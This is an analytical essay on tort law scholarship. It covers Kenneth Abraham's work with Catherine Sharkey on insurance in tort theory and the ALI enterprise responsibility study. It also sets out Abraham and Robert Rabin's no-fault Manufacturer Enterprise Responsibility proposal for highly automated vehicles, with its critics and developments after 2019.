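She thought the book made legal change look too harmonious. In 1964, for example, the Supreme Court abruptly overrode established libel law to protect criticism of public officials. She also noted the absence of juries from the book, a point Abraham conceded. She argued that judges create new torts more to prevent harm than to condemn blameworthy conduct. She was most surprised that a book co-written by Abraham largely left out insurance, and disclosed that he had already recruited her to help fill that gap.

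### Insurance in tort theory

In 2024, Abraham and Sharkey published *The Glaring Gap in Tort Theory* in the *Yale Law Journal*. They estimate that liability insurance pays as much as 80 to 85 per cent of all tort damages, yet find that leading theorists barely discuss it. They also collected decisions in which judges openly considered insurance, such as a 1968 case in which the California Supreme Court listed the cost and availability of insurance among the factors that determine a landowner's duties.

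They also argue that several familiar rules would not have survived without insurance. One is the "thin-skull" rule, under which a careless driver who gently bumps a person with brittle bones must pay for all the fractures, however unexpected. The argument is plausible, since the rule could ruin an uninsured driver over a small mistake, but it is hard to test because modern tort law has never existed without insurance.

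Abraham and Sharkey conclude that insurers have increased liability by fighting it. Insurers decide which cases to settle and which to appeal, and an appeal they lose may set a precedent that helps later plaintiffs. Abraham and Sharkey recommend that judges, but not juries, hear evidence on whether insurers would cover a proposed new liability.

Anthony Sebok, reviewing the article for Jotwell, said it was easy to quibble with its claims that insurance was the missing piece of tort scholarship and that noticing it would change the whole picture. *What is Insurance for Tort Law?* (2026), in the *Virginia Law Review*, responds in more detail. It finds that philosophers of tort had considered insurance and decided that it lay outside their subject, so the paper tries to persuade them on their own terms. If tort law exists to make wrongdoers repair the harm they do, the paper argues, a victim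 whose wrongdoer has neither insurance nor assets has only "a pretense of the right to corrective justice".

The article agrees that courts may take account of insurance already on the market. It disagrees with Abraham and Sharkey about asking judges to predict whether insurers could cover a new kind of liability. Insurers themselves often cannot tell, and courts are unlikely to do better.

### Three changes that nobody predicted

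Abraham's "The Liability Revolution That No One Saw Coming", in volume 78 of the *Florida Law Review* (2026), is about the difficulty of prediction. It develops themes from *The Long-Tail Liability Revolution* (2021), where he suggested that lawsuits over new technologies might transform the law in a similar way. The 2026 article describes three developments that he thinks lawyers, insurers and scholars failed to foresee.

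One was the arrival of mass torts in the 1970s, when large numbers of people sued over products such as the pregnancy drug DES and the herbicide Agent Orange. Workers and consumers had been exposed to more toxic substances since the middle of the century, but the injuries took time to appear, and victims' lawyers had not yet learned to organise litigation on that scale.

Old policies also imposed enormous costs on insurers. Around 1960, insurers revised their standard business policy to cover harm that builds up over time as well as sudden accidents. In 1980 Congress passed CERCLA, which made companies pay to clean up toxic waste sites. Suppose a company's factory leaked chemicals for twenty years, and the company bought $1 million of cover each year. Its insurers might have expected to pay no more than $1 million for one event, but the company could now claim on up to twenty policies.

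The third was the end of the long expansion in the grounds for liability, which Abraham dates from about 1915 to 1980. In 1980 the California Supreme Court let a woman harmed by DES sue its manufacturers for damages in proportion to their market shares, because she could not identify which one had made the pills her mother took. Many lawyers expected more decisions of this kind, but the tort reform movement soon prevailed.

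This date is hard to reconcile with Abraham and Sharkey's reference, two years earlier, to a "continuing expansion" of liability. Both can be right if courts stopped adding grounds for lawsuits while the sums paid kept rising. Abraham and White drew the same distinction between doctrine and payments for earlier decades.

Abraham mostly does not blame the experts, because there were few clues and many of the changes happened separately in different states. He also thinks that legal training focuses on problems that have already arisen, and that lawyers may be too confident that courts and legislatures can repair damage afterwards. He suggests funding research on prediction and having large insurers share their own research. Insurers could also sell policies lasting several years, which would force them to think further ahead.

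John Goldberg reviewed the article for Jotwell in March 2026. Abraham and Sharkey had criticised his book for giving insurance less than two pages. He called the article rich and very interesting, but thought its thesis depended on exactly what people should have predicted. Insurers might have foreseen some liability for toxic waste without foreseeing a law as severe as CERCLA. "Mass torts" were already discussed by name in a law journal in 1954, although today's huge settlements would probably have surprised its readers. Goldberg also questioned whether the expansion had really ended, since very large injury suits continue and some courts have found new grounds for them in public nuisance law.

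He added that lawyers sometimes make their own predictions come true. Those who predicted that the Supreme Court might limit punitive damages spent years bringing cases that helped persuade it to.

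## Work with Robert Rabin and the proposal on automated vehicles, 1986 to 2026

### The American Law Institute study

Abraham and Robert Rabin had known each other's work for decades before they wrote about self-driving cars. Rabin, a tort scholar at Stanford, has also studied tobacco control and the compensation of victims of the 11 September attacks. Both were associate reporters under Paul Weiler of Harvard on the American Law Institute's study of enterprise responsibility for personal injury.

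The study began in 1986, when liability insurance had become so expensive that some doctors and businesses struggled to buy it. Fourteen scholars worked on the study for five years and published two volumes in 1991. According to Nolan and Ursin's *Foreword, Symposium on the American Law Institute's Reporters' Study on Enterprise Responsibility*, the scholars concentrated on products, medical treatment, workplaces and toxic substances, which produced the largest claims, and did not focus on car accidents.

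Abraham, Rabin and Weiler (1993), in *Enterprise Responsibility for Personal Injury*, defended the study's main proposals. Jury awards for pain and suffering were so unpredictable that insurers had trouble pricing cover. The study therefore recommended a scale that would give the most to young people with severe injuries. Courts would also deduct whatever the victim received from health or disability insurance. In exchange, a defendant who lost would pay the victim's lawyer. The three men strongly opposed caps on damages because caps reduce awards most for the most severely disabled.

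Their boldest idea was to compensate people whose diseases might have come from pollution according to the probability that it was the cause. Suppose the evidence shows a 30 per cent chance that a factory's chemical caused a woman's cancer. Under ordinary tort law she recovers nothing, because she must show that the chemical more probably than not caused it. Under the study's proposal she would recover 30 per cent of her losses. If the chance were 60 per cent, she would recover 60 per cent instead of the full amount.

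For medical injuries, the study proposed that hospitals alone should be liable for their doctors' negligence. A hospital can change its procedures after a series of mistakes, of which a single surgeon may see only one. The study also recommended that some hospitals try no-fault compensation, which patients could accept or refuse before treatment.

Lawyers for injured people disliked the damages proposals, and lawyers for companies disliked the pollution proposal. The ALI's Council ended the project without a vote of the members. The abstract of *The American Law Institute's Reporters' Study on Enterprise Responsibility for Personal Injury* (1993) gives a milder account, in which the Council endorsed the study's value for debates on tort reform. O'Connell and Oldfather (1993), in *A Lost Opportunity*, complained that the study lacked vision and urgency. Jeffrey O'Connell had helped to design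 no-fault car insurance and wanted to abolish much more of tort law. Abraham and colleagues thought that abolishing tort was politically hopeless, and pointed out that even their own proposals had gone further than the ALI would accept.

### From hospitals to cars

The two men gave different reasons for turning to automated vehicles. In a 2018 interview with the University of Virginia School of Law, Abraham said that drivers cause most accidents today but that cars will cause most of them once nobody is driving. Manufacturers pay only for defects, and a vehicle's design is rarely the cause of a crash. Rabin said in Stanford Lawyer's *Stanford Law Professor Robert Rabin* that he was "not particularly interested in cars" but had always been drawn to current policy questions.

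He had nonetheless published a chapter in 2017 on the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal car safety regulator. In *Automated Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents* (2019), Abraham and Rabin used it to argue that the agency was unlikely to keep up with self-driving software. A 2015 audit of the agency's handling of faulty General Motors ignition switches found that it gave manufacturers too little guidance on what to report, did not properly check the data it received, and had staff who were inadequately trained in statistics. The agency also preferred recalls to writing new safety standards. Abraham and Rabin therefore wanted liability to give manufacturers a strong financial reason to prevent crashes.

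Abraham and Rabin opened the article by comparing their plan to workers' compensation, which they said promotes safety and compensates people better than tort did. Abraham gave a less favorable account in *The Liability Century*, where he found that coal mining accidents rose under workers' compensation.

Abraham and Rabin's proposal closely resembles the ALI study. Under the study's plan, one hospital would have answered for many doctors, and under MER one carmaker would answer for many parts suppliers. In both cases the organisation that coordinates the work pays, and its partners settle their shares with it by contract. It is reasonable to infer that the earlier project shaped the later one, although Abraham and Rabin do not present their proposal as a sequel.

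### The trouble with "defect"

Suppose a self-driving car with no broken parts fails to notice a cyclist against a bright sky and hits her. She has to argue that the car's design was defective, and many courts would require her to identify a reasonable alternative design that would have prevented the accident. Abraham and Rabin recommended that test in 1993.

They doubt that it will work well for HAVs. The cyclist's experts would have to show that different software would have detected her, and that it was feasible and worth its costs. Manufacturers may protect their software as a trade secret. If most of them use similar software, she will have few alternatives to point to. Machine learning makes this harder, because the program keeps changing as it learns from new driving data. Warnings, another basis for products liability, matter much less when no human has to take over.

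A court could still decide such a case, but doing so might cost more than it was worth. Abraham and Rabin accept in a footnote that recorded data may make it easier to find out what happened in a crash. The data would help prove causation but would not settle whether the software was good enough.

Their evidence on cost is old and mixed. They cite a 1987 study in which lawyers on both sides of car cases took 45 cents of every dollar spent, but also a 1991 estimate that full no-fault for ordinary car accidents would reduce transaction costs only from 33 to 26 per cent. The saving could be larger for HAVs, since disputes over software need more expert evidence than disputes over whether a driver ran a red light.

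### How the scheme would work

Congress would have to pass a statute overriding state law, because a car's software carries the same risks in every state. The scheme would start when highly automated vehicles (HAVs) made up 25 per cent of registered vehicles. Abraham and Rabin call this figure a placeholder, chosen so that the law would not treat a small number of vehicles very differently from the rest.

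The proposal would cover Level 4 and 5 vehicles but not Level 3, in which a human must be ready to take over. If it covered Level 3, the fund would have to work out after each crash whether the person or the car was to blame. Abraham and Rabin also considered letting manufacturers choose whether to join. They rejected this for the time being because a company facing many suits over a bad design might join to escape them instead of fixing the design.

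The scheme would cover bodily injuries "arising out of the operation" of an HAV. Passengers, pedestrians, cyclists and other bystanders could claim. An injury would need a real causal link to the HAV's operation, but the HAV would not have to be defective. Someone who walks straight into the path of an HAV might therefore get nothing, although Abraham and Rabin expect such cases to be rare. Owners could not claim for injuries caused by their own negligence, such as failing to install a software update, but the fund would have to prove the negligence. The scheme would not pay for damaged property, which owners can insure.

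In return, injured people would lose most of their tort claims against manufacturers and parts suppliers, even for an ordinary fault such as failed brakes. They could still seek punitive damages for outrageous conduct where state law allowed it. They could also sue outsiders, such as a hacker or a vandal who dropped a rock from a bridge.

At first, each manufacturer would pay into the fund according to its market share. Later it would pay according to the number and severity of injuries involving its vehicles, so a company whose cars hurt fewer people would pay less. Abraham and Rabin prefer this to making owners buy first-party insurance. An owner cannot control how an HAV drives, and higher premiums would affect a carmaker only if buyers compared them and chose other cars. Abraham's doubts about insurers as safety regulators also support this preference.

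The same logic applies to the "trolley problem", the question of whom a car should endanger when it cannot avoid hitting someone. Abraham and Rabin say that the manufacturer would bear the cost of whatever choice it programmed. This does not determine which choice is right, and they accept that regulators might have to impose one.

The owner's car insurer would receive each claim and pass it to the fund for a commission, much as private insurers handle federal flood insurance. An official in each state would decide disputes, usually from documents alone, with a limited appeal to a federal court. Abraham and Rabin acknowledge that hearings in other no-fault programmes have become adversarial, but expect fewer arguable cases under their proposal.

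### What an injured person would receive

MER would pay medical costs without an overall limit, minus small deductibles and copayments. An injured person might pay $25 for an office visit and up to 10 per cent of a hospital bill, with a ceiling of perhaps $1,000. She could receive up to $1 million for lost wages, adjusted for inflation, and up to $500,000 for pain and other non-economic loss under a schedule of permanent or long-term injuries. If she died, her heirs could receive up to $1 million. MER would be more generous than workers' compensation and car no-fault, which offer wide cover but pay only for economic loss, as Rabin had observed in *Reflections on Tort Reform* (1988).

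Suppose an HAV crashes and permanently injures Ann, a well-paid passenger. She has $300,000 in medical bills and will lose $1.4 million in wages. Under the schedule, she would get $400,000 for her injury, while a jury would give her $900,000 for pain and suffering. If she sued, her lawyer would take a third of any award, but she would need no lawyer to claim under MER.

| | MER | Successful defect suit |
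|---|---:|---:|
| Medical bills | $299,000 | $300,000 |
| Lost wages | $1,000,000 | $1,400,000 |
| Non-economic loss | $400,000 | $900,000 |
| Lawyer's fee | $0 | −$867,000 |
| Ann keeps | $1,699,000 | $1,733,000 |

Ann would receive slightly more in court if she won, but she would have to pay her experts out of that sum, and she would get nothing from the manufacturer if she lost. MER would pay her in instalments without requiring her to prove a defect. If a more generous jury awarded $3 million for pain and suffering, she would keep about $3.1 million, so some badly injured people with strong evidence would receive much less under MER than in court.

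The wage limit leaves Ann $400,000 short. Abraham and Rabin defend the limit by arguing that every buyer would pay for the scheme through the price of the car, so a higher limit would make poorer buyers subsidise the incomes of richer ones. They suggest letting buyers pay extra for cover of up to perhaps $10 million. If the car's owner had bought this cover, it would make up all of Ann's lost wages. The limit is still hard to reconcile with their earlier opposition to caps, because it affects only people with very large losses.

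They also reversed their position on whether other insurance should pay first. In 1993 they wanted health and disability insurance to do so because it is cheaper to run. Under MER the fund would bear the cost first and reimburse a health insurer that had already paid the hospital. This adds paperwork, but manufacturers would have less reason to prevent injuries if health insurers bore the cost.

### Crashes with conventional cars

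HAVs will share the road with conventional cars for decades, and Abraham and Rabin are less definite about crashes between the two. They describe three ways to compensate the occupants of the conventional car. The occupants could keep their present right to sue, which would bring back the disputes over software. They could claim from the MER fund, which would encourage manufacturers to design cars that avoid bad human drivers. Or they could buy their own no-fault insurance with similar benefits.

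Access to the fund raises a question of fairness. If a drunk driver swerves into an HAV, its manufacturer might have to pay for his injuries, and buyers of HAVs would ultimately cover the cost. Abraham and Rabin take this concern seriously and suggest excluding cases in which the driver was extremely negligent and the HAV barely contributed, and perhaps giving buyers a temporary tax credit. They seem to lean towards access to the fund but never plainly choose it.

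Abraham and Rabin take a firmer position on people injured inside the HAV. These people would claim from the fund, and Abraham and Rabin would prefer that they lose the right to sue the other driver. If Congress found that too drastic, the injured people could sue the driver for losses above the MER limits.

The open question would matter most at the beginning. If a quarter of cars were HAVs and every car were equally likely to collide with any other, about 56 per cent of two-car crashes would involve only conventional cars, 38 per cent one of each, and 6 per cent two HAVs. The real proportions would depend on how much and how safely each kind drives, but for years the fund would probably deal with far more mixed crashes than crashes involving only HAVs, for which Abraham and Rabin worked out their rules most fully.

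### Critics and replies

Mark Geistfeld would keep the defect test but make it easier to apply. Under his proposal, a manufacturer would avoid liability for its design if it had warned buyers of the remaining risk and testing showed that the vehicle was at least twice as safe as conventional ones. Abraham and Rabin think this standard is too low. If conventional cars have 100 crashes over a given distance and most HAVs have 15, an HAV with 45 would pass Geistfeld's test despite being three times as dangerous as its competitors. They add that a chainsaw guard can be defective even if it makes the saw twice as safe as it would be without one.

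The two proposals conflict less than this suggests. Geistfeld meant his standard for the transition to autonomous vehicles and expected a different one once they became normal. Abraham and Rabin would leave ordinary products liability in place until many HAVs were on the road, and only then begin MER.

Vladeck (2014), in *Machines Without Principals*, went further than Geistfeld by proposing to drop the defect requirement. He would make manufacturers and parts suppliers jointly liable, so that a victim would not have to work out which company caused the crash. Abraham and Rabin broadly agree but would hold only the carmaker responsible. The carmaker can estimate how often a supplier's sensors will fail and negotiate a lower price or a promise of repayment. Holding only the carmaker responsible would spare the victim a dispute between companies, though a small carmaker might struggle to get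 good terms from a dominant software supplier.

Other writers feared that heavy liability would slow the development of HAVs. Abraham and Rabin expect the profits to be large enough to prevent this, and think manufacturers would find regular payments to a fund easier to predict than lawsuits. In his 2018 interview Abraham added that drivers would save money by no longer buying liability insurance, but the published article says owners would still need some, for example in case they neglected to maintain the car.

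In *Commuting to Mars*, Ryan Calo (2019) of the University of Washington objected to planning so far ahead. He called the scheme sensible for the way people use cars now, but expected technology companies or cities to own fleets of driverless vehicles. He thought a single federal law would stop states from experimenting, and noted that workers' compensation itself varies by state. He also asked why the argument about inscrutable software should apply to cars and not to other robots.

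Abraham and Rabin replied in *The Future is Almost Here* (2019) that waiting is also a choice, because products liability will apply to HAVs unless the law changes. They argued that whoever makes the vehicles can pay into the fund, whether that is Ford or Google, and that the 25 per cent threshold leaves time to see how people travel. American law usually deals with one kind of accident at a time, so Congress could consider drones or surgical robots when the need arose.

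Abraham and Rabin's reply about waiting is persuasive, but their claim that it does not matter who owns the cars is less convincing. Their claims process relies on the owner's insurer, and they defend it partly by saying that most passengers will be members of the owner's family. A stranger injured in a driverless taxi has no such connection to the owner. This is an administrative problem that does not justify abandoning the scheme, since the fund could deal with her directly or through the taxi company's insurer.

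Ellen Bublick, who reviewed a draft for Jotwell in 2018, admired its practicality but was struck by how little the new technology had changed the legal ideas, which came from older arguments for enterprise responsibility. She also asked when a crash is attributable to the vehicle. If an HAV skids on snow because a road sensor has failed, the weather, the road and the software may all have contributed. The published article covers careless pedestrians and lets victims sue over bad road design, but it leaves out how the fund should treat bad weather. A broad reading of "arising out of the operation" would cover the skid and avoid a long investigation, but would make carmakers pay for more risks they cannot control.

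### After 2019

Abraham and Rabin reported in the article that not even Level 3 vehicles were on sale yet. They cited a prediction that Level 4 and 5 vehicles would be on the roads by the mid-2020s, which proved broadly right. By 2025 Waymo, a sister company of Google, was selling driverless taxi rides in several American cities. But its fleet numbered only in the low thousands, and the scheme's trigger, a quarter of the country's registered vehicles, would be more than 70 million. One forecast in the article, based on cautious assumptions, put adoption at 24.8 per cent by 2045, still just short of the trigger.

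Abraham and Rabin also cited estimates that accidents would eventually fall by 80 to 90 per cent. Waymo has reported about 80 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the areas it serves. This supports the estimate for its own cars, but national accident rates cannot fall that far while people do nearly all the driving.

No American legislature appears to have adopted anything like MER. Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 is a partial equivalent. If an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must pay the injured person, who therefore does not have to sue over the software. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer, but may have to sue to do so.

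Abraham has since written about AI again, in his 2026 essay on insurance with Catherine Sharkey. He is also one of the many participants listed for the American Law Institute's project *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, which the Council approved in October 2024. The list begins with Geistfeld and includes Calo and Sharkey. The project will draw its principles from existing common-law tort doctrines, so it is more likely to refine the idea of a defect than to replace it with a fund that only Congress could create.
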